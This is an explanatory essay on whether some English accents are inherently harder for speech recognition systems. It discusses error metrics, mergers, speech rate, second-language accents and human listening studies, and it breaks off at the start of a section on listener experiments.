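# Is Any English Accent Inherently Harder for Speech Recognition?

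## What the claim says and how a recogniser handles accents

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. People use it to caption videos, take dictation from lawyers and doctors, and give spoken instructions to phones, cars and chatbots. It is very accurate on some material. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts the error rate on English audiobooks at around 2% of words. Recognisers make more errors on conversation and noisy recordings. They do best on the varieties of a language they were trained on, which for English have mostly been the standard ones. Over the past decade, researchers have found more errors for Scottish speakers than for Californians, for Black Americans than for white Americans, and for non-native speakers than for native speakers.

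In *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022) wrote that there is "no technical barrier" to building a recogniser "which works well on any particular accent". The remark comes in their introduction, between the observation that everyone has an accent and the paper's main question, which is why accuracy then varies as it does. They offer no experiment, derivation or citation for it. The remark rules out a technical explanation before they present their own, in which the errors of three commercial services follow the geopolitical power of the United States.

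People who build recognisers have described the matter differently. *Accented Speech Recognition* (Hinsvark, Delworth and colleagues, 2021), a survey by a team at the transcription company Rev.com, says that accents present "hard challenges" for both data collection and modelling. The two statements may not conflict, since a job can be hard and expensive even if no technical barrier exists. Whether they do depends on what "no technical barrier" means, and it can mean at least four things.

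### Four readings

The most modest reading, *reachable accuracy*, is that for each accent, somebody could build a recogniser that transcribes it well. This leaves open how much speech they would have to record, what the work would cost, and whether the system would be useful to other speakers. The phrase "any particular accent" fits this reading best. Refuting it would require an accent that no recogniser could transcribe well, however much of it the developer collected. It would also require a standard for "well", which DiChristofano and colleagues do not set.

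The stronger *equal data* claim is that a recogniser trained on the same amount of speech in two accents, from the same number of speakers and in the same recording conditions, should have the same error rate on both. Anyone who attributes the whole gap to unbalanced training sets is committed to something close to this. DiChristofano and colleagues are not, because they point out that a learning algorithm that minimises average error may sacrifice accuracy on a small group even when the training set contains that group in proportion to its numbers. They also doubt that the gaps will close by themselves as more people use the products. Their argument concerns proportional rather than equal shares of data, so it doesn't contradict the equal-data claim, but it makes their paper a poor source to cite in support of it.

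Another version of the claim, *one model*, is that a single system can reach good accuracy for all accents at once. Reachable accuracy requires only that each accent have some system that recognises it well. A company could meet that requirement by running a separate recogniser for each accent, with a component in front that identifies the speaker's accent and picks the recogniser, but this would show nothing about whether one model could handle every accent. Hinsvark and colleagues cite work in which a simple pooled model did worse than accent-specific ones, but they add that separate models are cumbersome to run and cost more to maintain. Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the same trade-off in a Google paper also called *Accented Speech Recognition*. A single model also avoids the errors that come from misidentifying the speaker's accent.

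Finally, *equal cost* means that no accent costs more to serve than another. The cost includes finding and recording speakers, paying transcribers who can understand them, and testing the result. According to Hinsvark and colleagues, accurate transcripts are hard to get for any speech, and harder for speech with accurate accent labels. If so, equal cost can fail even where equal data holds, because a hundred hours of speech would cost more in one accent than in another.

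Evidence for one reading of the claim may not support the others. Aksënova and colleagues took recognisers that had already learned from large amounts of untranscribed speech and added roughly 45 hours of accented recordings to the final stage of training. The error rate on an accented test set fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while on a control set of short spoken queries it stayed at 6.7%. This is encouraging for the reachable-accuracy reading, and somewhat encouraging for the one-model reading, since accuracy improved on accented speech without getting worse on the short queries. It has no bearing on the equal-data reading, because the hours were not matched across accents and the remaining gap between 20.4% and 6.7% reflects differences in what people were saying as well as in accent. The experiment also did not estimate what the 45 hours of recordings cost. If equal training left recognisers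 equally inaccurate on every accent, the equal-data reading would be true but the reachable-accuracy reading would still be in doubt.

### Accent, dialect and first language

Aksënova and colleagues call their control recordings "non-accented". Linguists would object to the term because in linguistics an accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including individual sounds, rhythm, stress and intonation, so every speaker has one. *Everyone has an accent* (Markl and Lai, 2023) compares this usage with how papers at Interspeech, a major speech technology conference, use the word. When people say somebody has "no accent", they usually mean that the person speaks the standard variety.

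A dialect includes vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation. Accent and dialect often go together, but many people speak standard English in a Newcastle or Glasgow accent. African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, differs from standard American English in grammar and vocabulary as well as in sound. Speech engineers tend to treat "accent" and "dialect" as the same thing, and DiChristofano and colleagues say in one passage that accent affects word choice and sentence structure. But their recordings come from an archive in which everyone reads the same paragraph aloud, so the speakers can differ only in how they say it.

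Pronunciation affects how sounds map to written symbols, as Aksënova and colleagues explain, whereas a dialect's grammar and vocabulary affect which sequences of words are likely. A claim about accents in the strict sense could therefore be true even if the same claim about dialects were false.

Accents also differ by whether English is the speaker's first or second language. Somebody who grows up speaking English in Liverpool shares much of their sound system with the people around them, because they learned it from them. For second-language speakers, most models of language learning hold that the sound system of the first language shapes how they perceive and produce the sounds of a later one. Some features are common to learners from many backgrounds, such as slower speech, or difficulty with the "d" at the end of "bad" and with the weakened vowels of unstressed syllables. But Markl and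 Lai stress that learners vary widely even when they share a first language, since their English also depends on when, where and how they learned it. "Spanish-accented English" is therefore a looser category than "Liverpool English", and a sample of a few speakers is likely to represent it less well.

The boundary between the two groups is unclear, because English has many native varieties and many of its native speakers also grew up with other languages. One study in Markl and Lai's survey offered listeners the categories "native" (American, British, Australian) and "non-native" (Korean, Japanese, Philippine), but put Indian speakers on a separate scale from "subtle" to "very thick". Even so, *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that the internal representations of first-language and second-language speech were clearly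 separate in every system it evaluated.

### From waveform to text

Suppose someone says "hand me the pen" into a phone. The microphone produces a waveform, which the phone stores as a list of measurements, often 16,000 per second. Software cuts this list into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and calculates the energy in each window for each of 80 or more frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces them roughly as human hearing does. Each window yields a short list of numbers, called acoustic features, so one second of speech produces about a hundred lists. A word in ordinary conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, so "pen" takes up around 25 lists.

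For decades, engineers built the rest of the recogniser out of separate parts. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, list four components in this classical design: the feature extraction just described, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. The acoustic model scores how well each stretch of features fits each speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary, which *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes as manually curated, then connects the sounds to words. The language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, whatever the audio. With X for the acoustic features and W for a candidate sequence of words, the search looks for

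best W = the W that maximises P(X | W) × P(W)

where the acoustic model and the dictionary supply P(X | W), the probability of those features if the speaker said W, and the language model supplies P(W).

Many people in the southern United States pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike. For such a speaker the acoustic model may score the two words equally, so the choice between them depends on the language model. If that model makes "hand me the pen" ten times as likely as "hand me the pin", the search returns "pen". If the sentence was "I dropped the pen", the other words provide much less evidence for either choice.

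An unfamiliar accent or dialect can cause errors in any of these parts. The acoustic model may match a vowel to the wrong sound. The dictionary may lack the speaker's pronunciation, because dictionary makers usually work from one standard variety. A language model trained on standard prose will give low probabilities to sentences that are grammatical in the speaker's dialect.

End-to-end systems, which now dominate, combine these parts into a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the term "end-to-end" is used loosely, but commonly means one joint model that doesn't separate the acoustic model from the language model, as older systems did. An encoder first turns the acoustic features into a more abstract sequence of vectors, and the later stages differ between systems.

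One method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), outputs a letter or a blank for each time step, merges the repeats and drops the blanks, so that "p, p, blank, e, n, n" becomes "pen". It treats each output as independent of the others once the audio is given, and for that reason, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, it does not learn a language model along the way. An encoder-decoder does. Its decoder generates the transcript piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the audio and on the text so far:

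P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = the product over i of P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here the y's are the successive letters or word fragments. The dependence on earlier text amounts to a language model, although nobody can examine it in isolation. OpenAI's Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, works this way.

More recent designs use a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, as the decoder. In the usual arrangement, described in *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026), a speech encoder produces vectors, a network called a projector converts them into the form that the LLM takes as input, and the LLM generates the transcript. Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues (2026), in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model*, credit integrating LLMs with the recent improvements in speech recognition. On 4 September 2026, a system of this type was the most accurate on the Open ASR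 Leaderboard, a public ranking that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) presented in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. A far simpler IBM model, with an encoder and CTC but no LLM at transcription time, was only 0.7% behind.

In these merged systems, "acoustic model" and "language model" refer to two jobs, and how the work is divided between them can shift. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the more uncertainty the encoder resolves, the less is left for the LLM. When the encoder leaves a vowel ambiguous, the decoder chooses between the possible words using patterns learned largely from written text. This could help it correctly transcribe "pen" from a speaker who pronounces it like "pin", or it could lead it to replace an unusual but correct phrase with a more common one.

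### Counting the errors

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a transcript that a person has made. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If a speaker says "she left the pen on the kitchen table" and the recogniser outputs "she left the pin on kitchen table top", the output contains one substitution ("pin" for "pen"), one deletion (the second "the") and one insertion ("top"). The speaker said eight words, so the WER is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. When several alignments are possible, the scoring software uses the one with the fewest errors.

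Word error rate can exceed 100% when a recogniser invents long stretches of text, because inserted words count as errors but do not add to the number of words spoken. Every word has the same weight, so missing "the" counts as much as mistaking "pen" for "pin". Researchers usually normalise both texts before counting errors, so that differences such as "I'm" and "I am", or British and American spelling, are not counted as mistakes.

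DiChristofano and colleagues prefer word information lost to word error rate. It runs from 0 to 1 and treats insertions and deletions alike. It equals 1 − H² ÷ ((H + S + D)(H + S + I)), where H is the number of matching words and S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions. For the kitchen table sentence, H is 6, which gives 1 − 36 ÷ 64, or about 0.44. Their figures are therefore not interchangeable with word error rates.

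Error rates also depend heavily on the material. Jurafsky and Martin collect results from around 2023–24, with error rates of 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 11% on phone calls between family members, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The rate for interviews with speakers of African American English is 16.2%. Comparing that figure with the audiobook rate would show very little about accent, because interviews differ from audiobooks in many other ways.

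### Two ways to state a gap

Even with the same material and the same recogniser, there are two common ways to express an accent gap, and they can point in opposite directions. Take these invented figures for two accents, before and after an upgrade:

| | Accent A | Accent B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 20% | 10% | 10 percentage points | 2 to 1 |
| New system | 9% | 3% | 6 percentage points | 3 to 1 |

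The recogniser's errors fell from 20 to 9 per hundred words for speakers of accent A, and from 10 to 3 for speakers of accent B. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 10 percentage points to 6. However, the error rate for accent A rose from double that for accent B to triple, because errors fell by 55% for accent A and by 70% for accent B. The ratio of correctly recognised words instead moved closer to equal, from 80 against 90 to 91 against 97.

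In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch recogniser with and without techniques that artificially vary the training recordings, then tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and second-language speakers reading aloud. The techniques reduced the average error rate from 40.0% to 37.2%. Teenagers had the lowest error rate, and the average gap between them and the other groups barely changed, from 23.2 percentage points without the techniques to 23.6 with them. As a percentage of the teenagers' error rate, however, the gap rose from 108% to 128%, because the teenagers' error rate had fallen.

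*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers on American speakers of different ethnic groups who all read from the same set of sentences. The system with the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.45%, also had one of the larger ratios between groups' error rates, about 3 to 1, because its error rate for white speakers was only 2.79%. The smallest ratio, 1.58 to 1, belonged to an older system that got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong, a result the paper calls "low-accuracy parity". A developer who looked only at the ratio would choose this older system, even though it was the least accurate for every group.

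Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure of bias, particularly where error rates differ a lot in scale, though they accept that a plain difference shows the size of the disparity more directly. Ginjala and colleagues also use the ratio as their main measure, but advise reporting each group's own error rate beside it. That seems safer, because readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference from the error rates but cannot recover the error rates from only one of those measures.

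The measured gap also depends on which accents are compared. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the error rate of a standard accent from that of the accent with the highest average error in the same dataset, and reports the difference in percentage points. A single accent with a high error rate can therefore produce a large gap, even if the recogniser does well on all the others.

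## Theory: what could make one accent harder than another

### The error that even the best recogniser makes

Some mistakes would remain even if a developer had unlimited recordings of an accent and built the best possible recogniser from them. Sometimes the sound of a word and the words around it fit two different words, and then the most a recogniser can do is choose the likelier one. It will be wrong whenever the speaker meant the other. Averaged over everything that people say, these unavoidable mistakes make up the irreducible error:

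irreducible error = 1 − average of P(most likely word | sound and context)

If the most likely word has a probability of 99% on average, the best possible recogniser gets 1% of words wrong. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. In *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning*, Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2025) divide the error of any real recogniser into the Bayes error and an excess, which arises because its learned probabilities differ from the true ones. Their bounds show that the excess must be small when the learned probabilities are close to the true ones, and zero when they match. To apply this to sentences, they assume that the output and the correct transcript have the same number of words, which leaves out insertions and deletions.

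More training coverage can reduce the excess error for any accent, but not the irreducible error. The reachable-accuracy reading is therefore in doubt only if some accent has a high irreducible error. The equal-data reading is stricter because it requires accents to have about the same irreducible error and the excess to fall equally fast for each accent as the hours of training speech increase. The bounds do not determine how fast the excess falls.

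For English in general, the irreducible error seems to be low. Yang and colleagues cite a 1997 review in which human listeners misheard fewer than 1% of words in a wide range of conditions. The best possible recogniser would do at least as well with the same information, so the irreducible error in those conditions must also be below 1%. This limit applies to the speakers and recordings the review covered, and another accent could in principle exceed it.

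### What a merger costs

A merger, the loss of a distinction between two sounds, is the most obvious way for an accent to have a higher irreducible error. In the southern American accent, "pin" and "pen" sound the same, as they do for some speakers of General American, the accent Americans tend to regard as neutral, according to LibreTexts' *English Accents*. If speakers with this merger mean "pen" 70% of the time when they say "I dropped the pin/pen", the best possible recogniser will always write "pen" and be wrong 30% of the time.

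A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that merged pairs make up 1% of all the words somebody says, that the context fails to settle 10% of those, and that the best guess is then wrong 30% of the time. The added error is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0003

or 0.03 percentage points. That is three extra mistakes in 10,000 words, which is about an hour of talk.

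Measured accent gaps are often several percentage points. In the comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, even the system that did best on Black speakers had a gap of almost 5.7 points between Black and white speakers, nearly 200 times the figure in the example. With guesses that are wrong 30% of the time, mergers could produce such a gap only if context left about 19% of all running words undecided, and a conversation like that would be hard for anyone to follow.

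The result depends mostly on how often context fails, and there is good evidence that context usually works. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports an old experiment by Lee and Chen, who kept a recogniser's acoustic models the same and changed only its language model. When the language model used the two previous words instead of one, the word error rate fell from 7.4% to 5.1%, and the number of words the recogniser was effectively choosing between at each point fell from 110 to 58. Current recognisers can use the whole sentence.

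Context helps less with names and numbers. The poet Robert Bridges wrote in *On English Homophones* (1919) that telephone subscribers were asking the Post Office for numbers without a 5 or a 9, because callers confused the two. The words share a vowel, and nothing in a telephone number makes one digit more likely than another. The same problem arises with the names Don and Dawn when a speaker has merged the vowels of "cot" and "caught".

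The mistakes also fall unevenly on the two words of a merged pair, because a recogniser that always picks the likelier word will keep missing the rarer one. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, a current recogniser, got 2.19% of characters wrong in common homophones and 13.56% in uncommon ones. Adding a component to correct suspicious words lowered the error on uncommon homophones to 12.85% but raised it on common ones to 3.42%. Homophones in jokes are probably harder than most, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary speech, but the trade-off would apply to any merged pair. A Texan called Jenny may find that a recogniser gets her name wrong every time, even if mergers add almost nothing to her overall error rate.

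### Real counts of homophones

Standard accents have mergers too. In Received Pronunciation (RP), the prestige accent of southern England, "caught" and "court" sound the same because speakers pronounce "r" only before a vowel. Higgins (1996), in *English (RP) Homophones*, searched a learner's dictionary for words that RP speakers pronounce alike but spell differently, and found 2,782. He notes that pairs such as "caught" and "court" are not homophones for speakers who pronounce the "r", as most Scottish, Irish and North American speakers do. Bridges blamed the spread of the southern English standard for impoverishing the language. He listed words that the loss of "r" had made identical, such as "flaw" and "floor" or "lava" and "larva", and others that sound the same when people pronounce "wh" as "w", such as "which" and "witch".

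Most of Higgins's homophones are shared by nearly every accent, though. They include some of the most common words in English: "to", "two" and "too", "for" and "four", "no" and "know", "I" and "eye", "there" and "their". Recognisers have to resolve these from context for all speakers, and still transcribe clearly recorded audiobooks with very few errors. So they can probably also resolve pairs that only some accents merge, such as "pin" and "pen". Many of the shared sets are easy because one word is far more common than the others, as "I" is than "eye", but the same is true of many merged pairs.

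Ceolin (2020), in *On Functional Load and its Relation to the Actuation Problem*, counted the pairs of words that particular mergers make identical in sound. He took the 5,000 words parents use most often in recorded conversations with children, with separate lists for Britain and North America, and looked for pairs that differ only in the sounds that merge.

| Merger | Where it occurs | Pairs | Examples |
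|---|---|---|---|
| "cot" and "caught" | Much of North America | 5 | stock, stalk |
| "pin" and "pen" | Southern United States and elsewhere | 8 | tin, ten; gym, gem |
| "which" and "witch" | Most of North America | 7 | whether, weather |
| "writer" and "rider" | North America generally | 4 | metal, medal |
| "fell" and "fail" | Parts of North America | 12 | tell, tail; sell, sale |
| "near" and "square" | East Anglia and elsewhere | 22 | beer, bear; fear, fair |
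| "nurse" and "square" | Liverpool and nearby | 14 | fur, fair; her, hair |

Even these small numbers are somewhat too high. Ceolin regards most of the "cot" and "caught" pairs as noise because they include interjections such as "ha" and "ho", and one of the eight "pin" and "pen" pairs is "in" and the contraction "'n'". Several others, such as "win" and "when", "mini" and "many", or "since" and "sense", differ in part of speech, so grammar will nearly always distinguish them.

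A larger vocabulary contains more minimal pairs. Higgins's lists in *Minimal pairs for English RP*, which draw on a dictionary of 70,646 words (Higgins 2011), contain 100 pairs for the vowels of "near" and "square" and 174 for those of "cot" and "caught". The 174 is too high for American speakers. It includes "cot" and "court", because RP gives "court" the same vowel as "caught", but Americans who pronounce the "r" keep those two words apart.

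None of these counts can replace the invented 1% in the calculation, because they give the number of different pairs in a vocabulary, while the calculation depends on how often people say those words and how often the context leaves both possible. A merger of one pair of very common words could cause more errors than a merger of fifty pairs of rare ones. But 1% is unlikely to be far too low for most native accents, since the merged words are a handful out of several thousand. The counts also don't neatly separate standard accents from non-standard ones. The two longest lists in the table belong to regional British accents, while the "writer" and "rider" merger is typical of North American English as a whole.

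Mergers tend to do little harm, perhaps because the more harmful ones are less likely to happen. Linguists use the term functional load for how much a sound contrast helps to keep words apart, and have long suspected that contrasts with a high load are less likely to be lost. In *High functional load inhibits phonological contrast loss* (2013), Wedel, Kaplan and Jackson tested this on a large sample of mergers in progress and found that the number of word pairs a contrast separates helps to predict whether it will disappear. When Ceolin re-examined the English and Dutch cases, the pattern held for six of the seven mergers that remove a contrast everywhere, but for only three of the eleven that remove it in certain positions, such as before "l" or "n". Speech communities seem to avoid some of the most damaging mergers, though the accents in which "beer" sounds like "bear" are an obvious exception.

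### Fast and reduced speech

Some accents may be harder because their speakers talk faster or drop more sounds. Faster speech gives a recogniser less audio for each sound, and neighbouring sounds blend together more.

Research on different languages might suggest that speaking speed does not matter much. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary of work by Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), 17 languages carry between 5 and 8 bits of information per syllable. Predicting a 5-bit syllable is as hard as choosing among 32 equally likely syllables, and for an 8-bit syllable the number is 256. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable produce more syllables per second, so nearly all the languages convey about 39 bits per second. At that rate, speakers produce almost eight syllables a second in a language with 5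 bits per syllable and about five in a language with 8.

This balance doesn't easily apply to accents. Two English speakers who read the same sentence say the same words, but the faster one says them in less time. A fast English accent therefore demands more of the listener per second, unless its speakers also use more words to say the same thing.

In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues tested whether speed matters in practice. They ran Google's speech-to-text service on recordings of ten men, two for each of five British accents, who all gave the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions. Speech rate had the strongest effect of anything they measured. The two speakers from urban West Yorkshire were the slowest, averaging 72 milliseconds per speech sound, and had the lowest error rates, 9% and 10%. The fastest speaker, a man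 with a Multicultural London accent, averaged 62 milliseconds and had a 31% error rate. Across all ten speakers, the correlation between the average length of a speaker's sounds and his error rate works out at about −0.78.

The West Yorkshire result is surprising, because Hung and colleagues class that accent as marginalised and its two speakers used a great many regional features. Their error rates were still lower than those of the two RP speakers, which were 16% and 18%. Speaking speed cannot fully explain the differences. Two other men spoke almost as fast as the man with the 31% error rate, at 63 and 64 milliseconds per sound, but their error rates were 18% and 15%. One of them had the same Multicultural London accent but used fewer of its features. With two speakers per accent, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the accents and how much from the individuals.

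Reduced pronunciation can also merge words. In quick speech, people often drop the "t" from "mist", so that it sounds like "miss". This temporary merger raises the irreducible error in the same way as a permanent one. *Searching for homophony avoidance in English coronal stop deletion*, a study of Philadelphia speech, found no evidence that speakers take more care when dropping a sound would make two words identical.

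On the other hand, *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* (Bradlow, 2021) reviews studies in which native speakers shortened words most where the context made them easy to guess. A recogniser with a good language model should therefore restore many of the missing sounds. Reduced speech occurs in all accents, including the standard ones, so it can explain an accent gap only to the extent that some speakers reduce more than others or in ways the recogniser has not learned.

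If speed and reduction were what made an accent hard, second-language speakers should be easier for recognisers than native speakers. Bradlow compared recordings of set texts by 98 second-language speakers of English, from 21 language backgrounds, with recordings by 26 native speakers, and did the same on a smaller scale for French and Spanish. In all three languages, the second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second. They also used more syllables for the same text, because they pronounced ones that native speakers dropped. Both habits reduce the amount of information per second.

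### Spelling

A recogniser has to produce written words, so an accent might be harder if English spelling suits it badly. The best evidence on spelling comes from comparisons between languages. In *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy*, Taguchi and Chiang (2024) started with a model pretrained on untranscribed speech in 53 languages. They trained a separate copy for each of 25 languages, using 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) of transcribed speech per language. They then tested whether the error rate correlated with the complexity of the writing system or with the number of distinct speech sounds in the language.

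Languages with more complex writing systems tended to have higher error rates. In the main set of 12 languages, the share of characters that the model got wrong had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of different characters in the script, and 0.76 with how far a word's spelling depends on information beyond its sound. Its correlation with the number of speech sounds was −0.37, which was not significant.

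Taguchi and Chiang tested this more directly in three of the languages by writing the same speech in more than one script. The character error rate for Japanese was 58% in the ordinary mixture of Chinese characters and syllable signs, 30% in syllable signs alone and 17% in Roman letters. For Chinese, it was 63% in characters and 9% in Roman letters.

Part of this difference comes from how errors are counted. A Chinese character stands for a whole syllable, so one wrong sound makes the whole character wrong, while in Roman letters most of the syllable may still be right. Taguchi and Chiang therefore also estimated errors per second of speech, which they justify by citing Coupé and colleagues' finding that languages convey similar amounts of information per second. With this measure, the correlation with the number of characters fell from 0.85 to 0.49. For Korean, the script with the higher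 character error rate had slightly fewer errors per second. Chinese characters still produced more than twice as many errors per second as Roman letters. Among 13 further languages, all with scripts based on sound, no measure of complexity correlated significantly with the character error rate.

All accents of English share one alphabet and, apart from details such as "colour" and "color", one set of spellings, so the number of characters can't explain any accent gap. Accents do differ in how well pronunciation predicts spelling. English spelling preserves distinctions that some accents have lost, such as the "r" in "court" and the "wh" in "which", so it fits many Scottish speakers better than it fits speakers of RP. But this is part of the merger effect. When two words merge in sound and keep their separate spellings, the spelling becomes harder to predict from the sound, and the merger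 calculation already includes the resulting errors. The differences between accents are also tiny compared with the difference between Chinese characters and Roman letters.

The languages in the study had very different numbers of speech sounds, from 27 in Japanese to about 68 in Hindi, and the models learned the larger systems about as well as the smaller ones. An English accent should therefore not be harder to recognize just because it has a few more vowels than another. However, Taguchi and Chiang did not measure how similar the sounds are to each other or how consistently speakers produce them, and either of these could matter more than the number of sounds. They also warn that their results may not hold for other models or larger training sets.

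English had by far the lowest character error rate of the 25 languages, 3.2%, despite its irregular spelling. Taguchi and Chiang suggest that the starting model had been trained on more English than any other language, and that the English audiobook recordings were unusually clear. So the languages probably differed in how much earlier training data they had, even though the amount of transcribed speech was equal. A test of whether one accent is harder than another given equal data would have to match both.

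### Second-language speakers

Mergers may matter more in second-language accents. Learners often have trouble with English contrasts that their first language lacks, whether or not many English words depend on them. Japanese learners, for example, often struggle to distinguish "r" from "l". Higgins lists 657 pairs of words that differ only in those two sounds, and 466 that differ only in the vowels of "ship" and "sheep". The mergers of native accents look small by comparison. In the same dictionary, 61 pairs depend on the difference between "f" and the "th" of "thin", which many Londoners blur, and 20 on the difference between the vowels of "put" and "putt", which speakers in the north of England often pronounce alike.

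We would expect this if functional load restrains sound change within a speech community. Native speakers who began to confuse "right" with "light" and "ship" with "sheep" would keep misunderstanding each other. A learner, however, brings the sound system of another language, which developed without any need to keep English words distinct.

Suppose a learner's mergers affect 10% of running words, ten times as many as in the earlier example. With the other two figures unchanged, the added error is 0.3 percentage points. That is a small part of a gap of several points, but it would be noticeable in a recogniser that gets only 2% or 3% of words wrong. The added error could be larger if the learner's grammar and choice of words made the context less helpful. It could be smaller if the learner keeps the sounds partly apart, as many do, because a recogniser with enough training on similar speakers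 could pick up a difference that an untrained listener would miss.

Variation between learners is a separate difficulty. Training a recogniser on a hundred people who grew up in Liverpool prepares it well for the next one, but training it on a hundred learners with the same first language helps less with the next learner. One Spanish speaker's "ship" may sound like "sheep", while another, who moved to an English-speaking country as a child, pronounces both as a native speaker would. Each may be consistent, and a recogniser adapted to either speaker could allow for their pronunciation. A recogniser that has never processed the speaker's voice can't tell whether the sound "sheep" means "sheep" or "ship".

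The group therefore has a higher irreducible error than its members would have if the recogniser were well adapted to each of them. It probably also takes more training speech to cover, because a hundred learners will include many different systems and only a few examples of each. This is a bigger problem for the equal-data reading than for the other three, since a hundred hours of "Spanish-accented English" would probably leave more still to learn than a hundred hours from Liverpool.

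### When one model serves many accents

Two accents can also conflict when neither has a merger. To an American ear, a New Zealander's "pen" can sound like "pin". New Zealanders do not confuse the two words, because they pronounce "pin" with a different vowel. A recogniser built only for New Zealanders or only for Americans could therefore learn to tell the words apart. A single model for both has to match a similar sound to "pen" for one speaker and "pin" for another, without being given the speaker's accent.

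In effect, the best such model works out what the word would be in each accent and averages the answers, giving more weight to the accents that it thinks likely:

P(w | x) = the sum over accents a of P(a | x) × P(w | x, a)

Here x is all the audio the recogniser has received, P(a | x) is the probability that the speaker has accent a, and P(w | x, a) is the probability of the word w if the speaker has that accent. Training rewards a neural network for matching the probabilities in its training data. When the data mix several accents, this sum gives those probabilities, though the network doesn't compute it as an explicit step.

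Suppose that 90% of the training speech is American and 10% is from New Zealand. A speaker says a single word, which sounds like an American "pin". If an American said it, the word is "pin" with a probability of 95%. If a New Zealander said it, the word is "pen" with a probability of 95%. Assume also that the sound is equally common in both accents, so that hearing it does nothing to identify the speaker. Then

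P("pin" | x) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

and the recogniser writes "pin". On this sound it is wrong for 5% of the Americans and 95% of the New Zealanders, or 14% of speakers overall. If it wrote "pen" instead, it would be wrong for 86% of speakers overall. The recogniser is doing the best it can on average, and the minority accent pays for nearly all of it. DiChristofano and colleagues made the same point in general terms when they argued that proportional training data would not guarantee equal accuracy.

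A longer utterance can solve the problem, because other words reveal the accent. Suppose each further word is three times as likely to sound the way it does if the speaker is a New Zealander. The odds start at nine to one in favour of an American, so two more words make them even, and a third makes them three to one in favour of a New Zealander, at which point the recogniser will write "pen". With equal amounts of training speech from both accents, one extra word would be enough. If only 1% of the training speech came from New Zealand, it would take five. The smaller an accent's share of the training speech, the more its speakers have to say before the recogniser identifies their accent. This calculation treats each word as independent evidence, which overstates how much each one adds, since a speaker's vowels tend to shift together.

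This should matter most for voice commands, which are often only two or three words long. Separate recognisers for each accent would not help much, because the system would have to choose between them using the same second or two of audio. A phone that one person uses every day could do better if it stored information about that person's accent from earlier recordings.

The mix of accents in the training data can also differ from the mix among the people who use the product. Yang and colleagues examine a related problem, in which a recogniser has a perfect acoustic model but wrong estimates of how common each word is. In the worst case for a given mismatch, one sound fits two words, and the recogniser gives the less likely word a very slightly higher probability. If the true odds are 70 to 30, the error on that sound rises from 30% to 70%, because the recogniser always writes the less likely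 word. Wrong estimates of how common each accent is can have the same effect. A recogniser that treats American accents as nine times as common as New Zealand ones will make many avoidable mistakes in Auckland, even if its model of New Zealand pronunciation is perfect.

Strictly speaking, the one-model reading is false for very short utterances. A model that isn't told the speaker's accent can at best match one that is, and it will do worse whenever the same sound could be different words in different accents and nothing else reveals the accent. For longer utterances, the disadvantage should shrink towards zero, provided the model has been trained on enough speech in each accent to recognise it.

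People have the same problem. *Dialect Variation Influences the Phonological and Lexical-Semantic Word Processing in Sentences*, a study of German dialects, recounts an explanation of how the merger of "cot" and "caught" spread in Pennsylvania. In that account, immigrants had trouble learning to distinguish the two vowels, and local listeners who still relied on the distinction kept misunderstanding them.

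## Listening experiments: is an accent hard for everyone or only for some listeners?

When a recogniser does badly on an accent, the cause may be the accent itself or too little training on it. Human listeners help separate these causes, because every native accent has listeners who have heard it all their lives. If the accent were inherently hard, they should struggle with it too. Their error rate is also an upper limit on the irreducible error. Listeners who have never heard the accent give a much looser limit, so it matters who takes part in each experiment.

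### Listeners from London and Glasgow

In *Comprehension of familiar and unfamiliar native accents under adverse listening conditions*, Adank, Evans and colleagues (2009) played the same recordings to people from the London area and people from Glasgow. Half of the speakers had a standard southern English accent and half had a Glaswegian one. The London listeners had always lived in southern England and said they didn't know Scottish accents. The Glasgow listeners had always lived in Glasgow but also knew the southern accent, especially from national broadcasting.

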